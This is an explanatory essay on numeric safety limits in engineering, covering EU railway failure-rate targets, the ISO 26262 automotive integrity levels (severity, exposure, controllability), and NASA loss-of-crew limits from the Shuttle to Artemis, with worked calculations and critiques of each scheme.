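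The numbers match aviation's limits for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. Jovicic describes the railway safety levels behind them as similar to those of civil aviation, and Braband's *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation* (2012) makes the same comparison for the original 10⁻⁹. However, aviation's derivation was not carried over, and the Commission's regulation contains no railway equivalent of the inputs used in that derivation.

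The Commission had to check that the new targets would at least maintain existing safety, which took much longer than it had expected. The manufacturers supported a common limit early on. Braband, who was then working at Siemens, proposed one in *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (2007), and the European railway industry's association had already agreed to it.

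### When the design targets apply

A company that changes a railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The design targets apply only if the company estimates the risk explicitly and in numbers. They cover electrical and electronic systems, including software-controlled ones, but not operational or organisational changes or purely mechanical parts such as axles. As in process plants, the calculated rate covers only random hardware failures, and the company has to control design and software errors through its development methods.

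The targets mainly serve mutual recognition, so that a system approved in one member state does not need a new risk assessment in another. For this purpose, a country may demand stricter targets only through a formally notified national rule, and only to maintain its existing level of safety. A company may use a looser target if it can show that doing so maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned.

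The target can also be looser if something outside the system, such as an alert driver, can prevent the accident. Braband proposes a points system in which every two points allow a tenfold higher failure rate. A driver who follows a well-practised rule earns two points, plus one for good working conditions and one for a suitable level of stress. These four points raise the limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. If the driver's response depends heavily on another safeguard already counted, the driver loses three of the points and the limit is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹. No person can earn more than six points, a factor of 1,000, whereas aircraft manufacturers can often take full credit for a pilot's response.

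The SIL for a target can also be disputed, because 10⁻⁷ is exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Jovicic assigns it to SIL 2. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), which studies a driverless freight train, uses the same rate but assigns it to SIL 3. The choice affects how rigorous the supplier's software development must be, but not the permitted rate of hardware failures.

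### Different rules, different limits

The rules can give quite different limits for the same equipment. The table shows the limits they give for the hypothetical signalling system with ten functions, each of which could directly cause a collision with many deaths if it failed.

| Rule | Limit for all ten functions, per hour | Limit for each function | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum endogenous mortality, with a tenth for signalling | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
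| GAMAB, with four failures in 80 million hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| EU design target | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The strictest limit is 25 times lower than the loosest. Some difference is expected because the German rule protects an individual, GAMAB preserves the existing level of safety, and the EU target makes approvals transferable. But EU law lets the company choose between comparison with existing systems and explicit estimation, and the independent assessor may not impose either, so the company can choose whichever is easier to satisfy. The European Railway Agency defends comparison by arguing that experience has already confirmed the existing systems' safety. An explicit estimate relies on assumptions, and overly cautious ones can lead to needlessly strict requirements.

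Setting numeric targets still involves choice. Van Veen (2014), a railway safety consultant, points out in the conference paper *Is it safe enough?* that organisations fill in their own risk matrices, the tables that sort risks by severity and probability, so one company may reject a risk that another would tolerate. Van Veen regards calculation as a remedy, but concedes that for a completely new system most of the inputs would be educated guesses.

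The EU sets no number for subjects other than technical systems, but he also finds it easy to use "10⁻⁹ per X" for them. Changing the unit can change the figure's meaning, since 10⁻⁹ per year is far stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A more basic objection is that nobody has connected the limit for one function to the safety of a whole railway. Suppose a national network has 10,000 signalling functions that work around the clock, and each just meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Together they would fail dangerously about once in 11 years. With ten times as many functions, it would be almost once a year. The European Railway Agency acknowledged in 2009 that a mathematical model linking the two levels would be very difficult to build, and Jovicic wrote in 2017 that an overall criterion covering every contributor to safety was still not possible. The regulation therefore forbids using the targets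 for a country's whole railway system.

The total also depends on what counts as one function. If an engineer treats monitoring a set of points and locking them as two functions, each gets 10⁻⁹ and the allowance doubles. Braband would prevent this by fixing the level of detail at which engineers define functions. Jovicic instead recommends the lowest level at which a failure could directly kill someone, which leaves more to judgment. EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems*, commissioned by the Swiss and German railways, describes the practical application of the proposed targets as "still vague".

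### Traffic density

An hourly rate does not reflect how many trains depend on the equipment. If a signal wrongly shows green for an hour, the fault endangers 200 people on a rural line with two trains an hour and 100 passengers in each, and 16,000 on a commuter line with 20 trains an hour and 800 passengers in each. If both failures count as catastrophic, the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour on either line.

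One reply is that the EU targets already assume the worst about traffic. Engineers treat a failure that could directly cause an accident as if it always did, so the target is too strict for the quiet line rather than too lenient for the busy one. This answers the objection for the number of accidents but not for the number of deaths, because the strictest class includes any accident that typically affects many people. Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die in an accident. Sykora and colleagues (2018) find that limits on group risk usually determine how reliable a railway structure such as a bridge must be, because each person spends little time on or near it.

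An operator can include traffic by calculating the risk for a particular line. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) lists the inputs this would require for an automatic system that sounds the horn and applies the brakes: the timetable, the route's geometry, the train's braking properties, the probability of obstacles, the consequences of a collision and the number of passengers. A supplier that wants to sell the same equipment across Europe cannot know most of these in advance, and a limit that depended on them would have to be recalculated for each line.

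## Integrity levels for cars from severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rate each dangerous fault by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily a driver could cope. A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, without anyone having to specify how many deaths would be tolerable.

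The scales and the table are part of ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles. The aim of the current edition, ISO (2018), is to avoid "unreasonable risk". It defines that phrase by society's moral ideas about what is unacceptable, so engineers have no numeric risk target to divide up.

### The three ratings

Analysts rate hazardous events, each combining a fault with a driving situation, such as a loss of braking on a steep hill. They must rate the system as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own, so a carmaker can't get a lower class by promising a backup.

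| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible, such as an aeroplane landing on the motorway | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate: more than a 10 percent chance of any injury | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99 percent of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable: more than a 10 percent chance of injury level 3 or above | A few times a year, or less than 1 percent of driving time | At least 90 percent avoid harm |
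| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal: more than a 10 percent chance of injury level 5 or above | Once a month or more, or 1 to 10 percent of driving time | Fewer than 90 percent avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such rating) | Almost every drive, or more than 10 percent of driving time | (no such rating) |

The injury levels come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 3 is severe but not life-threatening, 5 is critical and 6 is extremely critical or fatal. S3 is the highest severity class, so a fault that could kill one driver gets the same severity rating as one that could kill fifty bus passengers.

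Exposure describes how common a situation is, and the consultancy Kugler Maag warns engineers not to confuse it with how often the fault occurs. Kugler Maag also notes that engineers often assume a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. On that assumption, a situation that takes up more than 40 hours a year is E4, and one that takes up 4 to 40 hours is E3.

### From ratings to a class

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the full table from the first edition of 2011. "QM" (quality management) means that the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

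| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that adds the three ratings: a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no ASIL (QM). A zero on any scale also means no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations in the table, half are QM and only one is D.

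The addition works because the scales are roughly logarithmic. According to ISO, each step from E1 to E4 and from C1 to C3 changes the probability by a factor of ten, so adding the ratings amounts to multiplying the probabilities. ISO doesn't say this about severity, but one step of severity offsets one step of exposure in the table. Ten severe injuries that people will probably survive therefore count the same as one that may well be fatal. This is a value judgment, but nobody has to defend it because it is only implicit in the table.

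ISO deliberately leaves how often the fault occurs out of the multiplication, because the class determines how far the carmaker has to go in preventing the fault. Process engineers instead start from the frequency of the accident. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 treats risk only implicitly, and that a single class covers both how far the risk must fall and how rigorously engineers must develop the system.

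### Two faults classified

Suppose that a fault makes a car brake hard at 120 km/h on a motorway while another car follows closely.

- **Severity:** ISO lists a rear or front collision at medium speed as an example of S3.
- **Exposure:** The car spends 100 of its 400 hours a year on motorways and has another car close behind for half of them. That is 50 hours, or 12.5 percent of driving time, so E4. (Following too closely is misuse, but ISO expects analysts to include misuse that they can reasonably foresee.)
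- **Controllability:** The driver behind has about a second to react. If fewer than 90 percent manage it, the rating is C3.

The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. If the other car were close behind for only a third of the motorway time, exposure would fall to 8 percent of driving time, or E3, and the class would drop to ASIL C.

The severity rating is also disputable. Ellims and Monkhouse (2012), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, point out that ISO never makes clear whether analysts should rate the worst outcome or the typical one. If they rate the worst, nearly every fault that affects a moving car's motion deserves S3. If they rate the typical one, S3 may never apply, because fewer than 10 percent of all accidents cause injuries of level 5 or 6. With S2 and E3, the same hard braking is only ASIL B.

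In a milder fault, the power steering stops assisting while the driver is parking, and the car bumps a pedestrian. ISO gives a low-speed pedestrian accident as an example of S2. Nearly all drivers would stop the car, so controllability is C1. Exposure is E4 if it is rated by frequency, because almost every drive includes parking, and the sum of 7 gives ASIL A. If exposure is rated by duration instead, and parking takes two minutes of a one-hour trip, it accounts for only 3 percent of driving time. Exposure is then E3, and the fault needs no ASIL.

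*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the exposure scale for this ambiguity between frequency and duration. Duration is the suitable measure for a fault that does harm only if it occurs during the manoeuvre, while frequency suits one that occurs earlier and goes unnoticed until the manoeuvre begins. The analyst therefore has to know which kind of fault it is, but the steering could fail in either way.

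Analysts can also lower exposure by dividing situations more finely. If they split those 50 hours on the motorway into wet and dry roads, each part probably falls below 10 percent of driving time and the class drops from D to C. Ellims and Monkhouse call this "salami slicing". Farmer's line for reactor accidents had the same weakness. ISO forbids a level of detail that lowers the class inappropriately and advises analysts to group similar situations, but doesn't say how similar they must be.

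### Where the ratings came from

The scheme comes from the risk graph, a decision tree that German engineers used for industrial control systems before IEC 61508 adopted it as one of its example methods. An engineer assessed the consequence, how often people were in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how likely the unwanted event was. The first three became severity, exposure and controllability, and carmakers dropped the fourth. According to *Automotive Software Architectures* (Staron, 2017), work on ISO 26262 began in Germany in the early 2000s, with IEC 61508 as the model.

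Controllability also derives from the European Community's DRIVE programme, which began in the late 1980s and whose researchers proposed judging a fault by how much control it left the driver. In 1994 the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British industry group, turned this proposal into five categories, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable", and assigned an integrity level to each. ISO adopted MISRA's guidelines as a technical report, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000). Designers using MISRA's approach only had to judge whether the driver would stay in control, not predict what an out-of-control car might hit.

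That is still hard to answer. Ellims and Monkhouse worked on motors built into a car's wheels. If one fails, it pulls the car to one side. They found research showing that drivers take from 0.3 to more than 4 seconds to brake in an emergency, and that some brake too little or not at all. But steering against a sideways pull is a reflex. German studies of steering faults had measured reactions of about 0.2 seconds and found how fast a car can turn before drivers can no longer correct it.

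Ellims and Monkhouse then triggered faults in a test car. In one run, the steering correction began after about 0.2 seconds and was complete by about 0.5. Larger faults did not noticeably change the reaction times in their 89 runs, but at a torque of 600 newton metres the car turned as fast as the German limit allowed. An engineer can therefore design the motor so that a fault never exceeds that torque. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that the attention paid to ASILs is misplaced, because it doesn't matter whether the class is right if the safety goal (the top-level requirement that a carmaker writes to prevent a hazardous event) is wrong.

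Nobody has data like this for most faults. A carmaker would need 29 test drivers, all of whom succeed, to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of drivers can cope, and 299 to show that at least 99 percent can. Experts therefore usually choose between C1 and C2 by judgment.

### The hardware figures

Once a safety goal has a class, ISO sets a limit on how often random hardware failures may violate it.

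| Class | Limit per operating hour | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million hours | Required |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million hours | Required |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ | Recommended |
| ASIL A | None | |

ISO wants the remaining risk to be "sufficiently low", which it explains as comparable to the risk of systems already in use and known to be safe. It derives none of these targets from a death rate. A carmaker may take its target from the table, from field data on a similar, well-trusted design, or from a calculation of that design's failure rate. Carmakers typically use the table when they have nothing better. The reasoning resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one, except that nobody has published the record of the old systems behind the 10⁻⁸ target. ISO also cautions that the targets "do not have an absolute significance"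 but are useful for comparing new designs with existing ones.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) instead traces the targets in existing safety standards to minimum endogenous mortality, the German railway rule. The targets for cars fit that rule only loosely. For a car driven 400 hours a year, one ASIL D safety goal at its limit gives 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures a year. If every failure killed the driver, three such goals would exceed the rule's allowance of 10⁻⁵ a year.

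ISO states no tolerable risk, but the limits imply one. The table below shows the implied risk for each limit for faults rated S3, which is the limit multiplied by the largest share of driving time and the largest share of drivers failing to cope that the ratings permit.

| Ratings | Class | Limit per hour | Share of driving time | Share of drivers who fail | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
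| S3, E4, C3 | D | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| S3, E4, C2 | C | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| S3, E3, C3 | C | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| S3, E4, C1 | B | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |
| S3, E3, C1 | A | None | 0.1 | 0.01 | No limit |

The implied risk is the same for ASIL C and D, at most one life-threatening event per 100 million hours for each safety goal. Keeping that risk constant would require limits of 10⁻⁶ for ASIL B and 10⁻⁵ for ASIL A. The actual limit for B is ten times stricter, and A has none, so the hardware limits are consistent with the ratings only for C and D.

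Carmakers can check each part separately instead of adding up the failure rates. By default, ISO divides the ASIL D limit by 100, so parts in the best class must have a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A carmaker may use a different divisor if it can justify the choice, for instance by counting the combinations of failures that would violate the goal.

A single failure is allowed to violate an ASIL D goal, although aviation rules would not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The carmaker must then either take dedicated measures, such as oversizing the part or running parts before sale to weed out weak ones, or use conservative data to show a failure rate below 10⁻¹¹ per hour. ISO also requires that at least 99 percent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware be either harmless by itself or covered by a safety mechanism. If that hardware has a total failure rate of one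 per million hours, the remaining 1 percent is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the ASIL D limit.

When two parts must both fail, the failure rate depends on how soon the owner repairs the first. ISO suggests assuming one more trip after a red warning light and 20 after an amber one, with an average trip of one hour. If each part fails once in 100,000 hours and the first failure turns on an amber light, both fail together at about 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 20 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. For lost comfort features, ISO assumes 200 trips, which would make the rate four times the limit.

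Like SIL figures, all these limits cover only random hardware failures. For software, a higher class means more demanding development methods. For example, ISO highly recommends comparing the finished code with the design model for ASIL C and D, but only recommends it for A and B.

### A million cars

A fleet of a million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, with one ASIL D safety goal at its limit, would have

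1,000,000 × 400 × 10⁻⁸ = 4 failures a year.

About 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, 36 times the ASIL D limit. At that rate, the million cars would cover 12 billion miles a year and be involved in about 144 deaths.

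A limit of four failures a year is strict compared with the 144 deaths from driving, but fairly generous compared with the few deaths that vehicle defects contribute to. Ellims and Monkhouse cite American data in which defects contributed to only 2 percent of accidents, and nearly all of those defects were in tyres and brakes. If the same share applies to deaths, defects play a part in about three of the 144. If every failure were fatal, one safety goal at its limit could add four deaths a year, more than doubling the deaths from defects. If one failure in ten kills somebody, it adds 0.4 deaths a year.

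### How far analysts disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts assign classes. They divided twelve people experienced in automotive safety assessments into three groups and asked them to rate two faults in a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. After two rounds they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on quantities such as speed and distance to the obstacle. They reshuffled the groups before the second and fourth rounds.

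| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, no rules | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3, with rules | Three different classes, up to two levels apart | Three different classes, up to two levels apart |
| 4, with rules | Three different classes, up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought the collision needed no special safety measures, while two others chose ASIL C. The rules helped less than Khastgir and colleagues had expected, partly because participants interpreted them differently. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they assumed every group would choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than the severity or controllability ratings.

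This was a small experiment with an unusual vehicle. The pod had no driver, steering wheel or pedals, so the groups had to decide what controllability meant, and they would probably have agreed more about an ordinary car. *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of real hazard analyses for testing language models, reports about 90 percent agreement between pairs of safety engineers. But these engineers had trained together on borderline cases and were reviewing finished analyses, which is easier than writing them from scratch. If they agreed 90 percent of the time on each of the three ratings independently, they would agree on all three only 73 percent of the time.

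ISO advises analysts to choose the higher rating when in doubt, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) gives the variation between analysts as another reason to rate pessimistically. Commercial pressure favours lower ratings, because a higher class makes development much more expensive. Khastgir and colleagues think that this bias explains some of the inconsistency. Shared reference data can reduce the differences between analysts. The German car industry's association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings, and the engineering society SAE gives worked examples for steering, braking and propulsion in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023).

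### Fleet size and the number of hazards

ISO forbids analysts to consider the number of vehicles when they rate exposure. Otherwise a carmaker could argue that a fault in an optional extra matters less because few customers buy it. The same limit therefore applies to a sports car that sells 10,000 units and to a component fitted in ten million cars. At the ASIL D limit, the 10,000 sports cars would together have one failure in 25 years, and the component would have 40 a year across all ten million cars.

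One defence of this is that every driver deserves equal protection, and that the benefits of driving grow along with the failures. This defence works for random hardware failures, which affect one car at a time. It is weaker for software errors, which could affect every car of a model in the same week, for instance when the weather turns cold. Fleet size matters most for these errors, and the hardware figures do not cover them.

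The limits also don't depend on the number of hazards. Each safety goal has its own limit, and ISO sets no total for the car. If a car had 36 independent ASIL D goals, each failing at its limit rate, dangerous failures would be as frequent as road deaths are now in the United States. Aviation connects the limit for one condition to a total for the aircraft by assuming a hundred catastrophic conditions, though that number may be arbitrary.

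ISO relaxes the limit when several systems work together. If up to ten systems could each violate the same ASIL D goal, each may have the full 10⁻⁸, for a total of up to 10⁻⁷. This lets carmakers build a lane-keeping function from existing brakes, steering and engine control without redesigning them, but the permitted failure rate rises as functions depend on more systems.

In practice the total is lower than simple addition gives, because safety goals often share hardware, so one failure can count against several of them, and many failures hurt nobody. ISO could also reply that it never offered the limits as a measure of a car's overall safety, which is consistent with its warning about their significance. But someone else must then decide how safe the whole car should be.

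### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. A 12-week ballot on the draft of the hardware part opened on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry (2026), and the parts on supporting processes and general guidelines went out the same day. The safety company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects it needed to cover. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the part that contains the three ratings a new title, "Product development at the item level".

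The draft hardware part still includes an evaluation of random hardware failures and still excludes how well a system performs when nothing has broken. Controllability may be the hardest rating to apply to newer cars. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that engineers need to re-examine the concept for cars in which a human and a machine share the driving, because the person expected to correct a fault may not have been steering when it occurred.

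## Loss-of-crew limits in human spaceflight

NASA limits the probability that a mission will kill or permanently disable at least one crew member, which it calls loss of crew. Unlike carmakers, who avoid saying how many deaths are tolerable, NASA states a number, and it measures the risk per mission rather than per hour.

The usual reference points for setting a limit are of little use here. Spacecraft have flown too seldom to have an accident rate like that of airliners, and the public's background risk is a poor comparison for astronauts, who volunteer for one of the most dangerous jobs there is. NASA's loss-of-crew limit for a stay on the International Space Station is 1 in 270, which allows one mission to carry nearly four times the risk that HSE tolerates for a worker in a whole year. NASA started from the Space Shuttle's record, asked for a large improvement, and then settled for what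 designers thought they could build.

### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

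NASA lost a second shuttle crew in 2003, when Columbia broke up during re-entry, and ended the shuttle programme in 2011 after 135 flights. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 4 in 10.

Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flying, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. collectSPACE gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with the loss of Challenger. At those odds, the expected number of losses in 25 flights was 2.6 and the chance of at most one was about 1 in 4, so NASA was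 fairly lucky to lose only one crew. For the end of the programme, *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (Bergin, 2015) quotes a figure of about 1 in 90 from the minutes of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

The risk fell unevenly. Hamlin found almost no improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the faults that contributed most. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia by about 35 percent. Between the two accidents, the risk rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety rule, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. A piece of foam from the tank later fatally damaged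 Columbia's wing.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

In May 2004, NASA's Astronaut Office reviewed what the next generation of launch vehicles should achieve. Its report, as quoted on Slashdot, said that a tenfold reduction in risk was achievable and should be the minimum benchmark. The astronauts wanted the chance of a launch disaster to be 1 in 1,000. However, "ten times safer than the Shuttle" can mean quite different numbers depending on which figure for the Shuttle's risk is the baseline.

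| Anchor | Shuttle's risk per flight | Ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch disasters only, late in the programme | 1 in 129 | 1 in 1,290 |
| Calculated risk of the last flights | 1 in 90 | 1 in 900 |
| Crews lost over the whole programme | 2 in 135 | 1 in 675 |
| Recalculated risk of the flights just before Challenger | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Constellation, the programme that was to replace the Shuttle, adopted a loss-of-crew goal of 1 in 1,000 for the whole mission, based on a 2005 study's estimate that this was possible. When designers began listing the hazards, they found they could not meet it, mainly because of micrometeoroids and orbital debris. NASA changed the goal to 1 in 270, a third of the Shuttle's risk at the end of its life. According to the minutes that Bergin quotes, the panel was sceptical even of this figure, but NASA said it could not come up with a better one. The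 threefold improvement therefore reflected what seemed feasible, and nobody argued that astronauts were owed that level of safety.

After the government cancelled Constellation, NASA applied the same loss-of-crew limit to the Commercial Crew Program, under which Boeing and SpaceX built capsules to carry astronauts to the space station. NASA did this "to keep an even playing field" with the cancelled design. The limit of 1 in 270 applies to a 210-day mission, including launch and return.

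Ascent and atmospheric entry also have separate limits of 1 in 500 each. Ed Mango, who managed the programme for NASA, explained in an interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2011) that under a single combined limit, a company with a very safe rocket might have decided it needed less protection on the way down.

In practice, the overall limit of 1 in 270 can be stricter for ascent and entry than their own limits of 1 in 500. A capsule that just met both of those limits would have a combined risk of 1 in 250, which exceeds the overall limit even without counting any risk in orbit. If debris accounts for 20 in 10,000 of the roughly 37 in 10,000 that the overall limit allows, only about 17 in 10,000 remain for ascent and entry together, or roughly 1 in 1,170 each if split equally.

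### Orbital debris

Mango named debris as the reason for the looser overall limit because the risk from debris grows with time in orbit. For example, a hypothetical capsule might have a risk of 15 in 10,000 from ascent and entry combined, plus 20 in 10,000 from debris over 210 days, with the debris risk proportional to time in orbit.

| Length of mission | Debris | Ascent and entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
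| 14 days | 1.3 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 1 in 612 |
| 210 days | 20 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 1 in 286 |
| 240 days | 22.9 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 1 in 264 |

The hypothetical capsule is more than twice as safe on a two-week trip as on a full stay. Shuttle flights lasted about two weeks, so "three times better than the Shuttle" understates the improvement that NASA asked for. Longer stays increase the risk. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) links to a report of SpaceX's Crew-12 coming home after eight months, or about 240 days. The capsule would miss the limit on a stay of that length.

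Estimates of debris risk are uncertain. Before a 2009 Shuttle flight to the Hubble Space Telescope, NASA calculated a 1 in 185 chance that debris would destroy the vehicle, with an error factor of 1.35, so the chance could have been anywhere from 1 in 137 to 1 in 250. In 2017, safety panel member Donald McErlean said that the loss-of-crew value for the new capsules depended very heavily on the choice of debris model, and that the models were validated "to some degree" but not perfect, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. SpaceNews reported that NASA put experiments on the station and on cargo capsules to improve the models.

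Debris is also much more prominent in the calculations than in the accident record, as John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team for NASA's first crewed Artemis flight, told reporters in 2026. Debris is the largest single risk in the models, but the damage that destroyed both Shuttles began during launch.

### What happened when the capsules fell short

By 2015 NASA doubted that either company could meet 1 in 270. It considered asking them for 1 in 200 and making up the difference itself, through inspections in orbit, a better-protected docking port or shorter stays. These measures would have to lower the risk by 1/200 − 1/270, or about 1 in 770, which is about a quarter of the total. The panel warned that some of them carry their own risks, such as the danger to an astronaut who goes outside to inspect a capsule.

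Two years later, the panel still thought both companies would probably miss the limits, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. Both companies added shielding against debris.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that different parts of NASA were planning to apply different tests. NASA had updated its debris model in 2014, after setting the requirement, and the new model made the limit harder to meet. The first four columns below show the limits and assumptions listed in GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program*. The last column applies each test to the invented capsule, assuming that the updated model doubles its debris risk to 40 in 10,000 and that inspections in orbit would reduce that risk to 24 in 10,000.

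| Who judges | Limit | Debris model | Counts inspections | Invented capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Updated | Yes | 1 in 256, passes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Former | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Former | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | Updated | No | 1 in 182, fails |
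| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | No | 1 in 182, fails |

The same capsule could satisfy Boeing's contract and violate SpaceX's. GAO concluded that NASA might certify a vehicle without a clear record of how much risk the agency had accepted.

NASA also disagreed internally about how binding the number was. A May 2011 safety memo set the limit at 1 in 150 and said exceeding it would start a review of whether to terminate the programme. The programme's manager told GAO that the loss-of-crew figure worked best as a design tool, and the panel said nobody should treat it as an absolute measure of actual risk. The extra shielding supports the manager's view, because the companies used the calculation to find where protection justified its added weight.

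In September 2018, executives of Boeing and SpaceX said they believed their companies now met the requirements (*Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*). According to GAO, NASA recorded that Boeing met the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. If the contracts still specified different debris models, the two findings are not equivalent.

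### Artemis and the lunar landers

The limits for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, are far looser. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general gave them as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. If the risks of the phases can be added together, that leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch and the journeys to and from the Moon.

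These figures are limits, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* makes clear, and the landers' actual risk could be higher or lower. Some news coverage presented the limits as estimates of the risk. The inspector general put the risk of the Apollo missions at 1 in 10. The Artemis limit is a third of that, and the Commercial Crew requirement is likewise a third of the late Shuttle's risk, though this may be a coincidence. The comparison also gave the limit for a 210-day station mission as 1 in 200, instead of the 1 in 270 in the contracts.

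At a risk of 1 in 30 per mission, the chance of losing at least one crew is about 7 percent over two landing missions and 29 percent over ten.

NASA declined to give an overall figure for Artemis II, the flight that took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Before the uncrewed Artemis I in 2022, it had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125, according to KRDO. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, quotes Honeycutt on loss-of-crew numbers in general: "I'm not sure we understand what they mean". Honeycutt told reporters that new rockets have succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a programme launching regularly might expect a failure rate of 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed the risk for Artemis II between those two rates.

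The inspector general's audit gives more detail on the landers' design and testing than on their loss-of-crew probabilities. Much like aviation regulators, NASA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. On SpaceX's lander, however, an elevator is the only way back to the cabin, about 115 feet above the ground. SpaceX is giving the elevator redundant mechanisms, and NASA is looking for another way into the cabin. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that the uncrewed test landings need not include the elevator, the airlocks or the life-support system, so astronauts would be the first to use them on the Moon. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* adds that NASA could not rescue a stranded crew, so a failure that stranded them would probably kill them.

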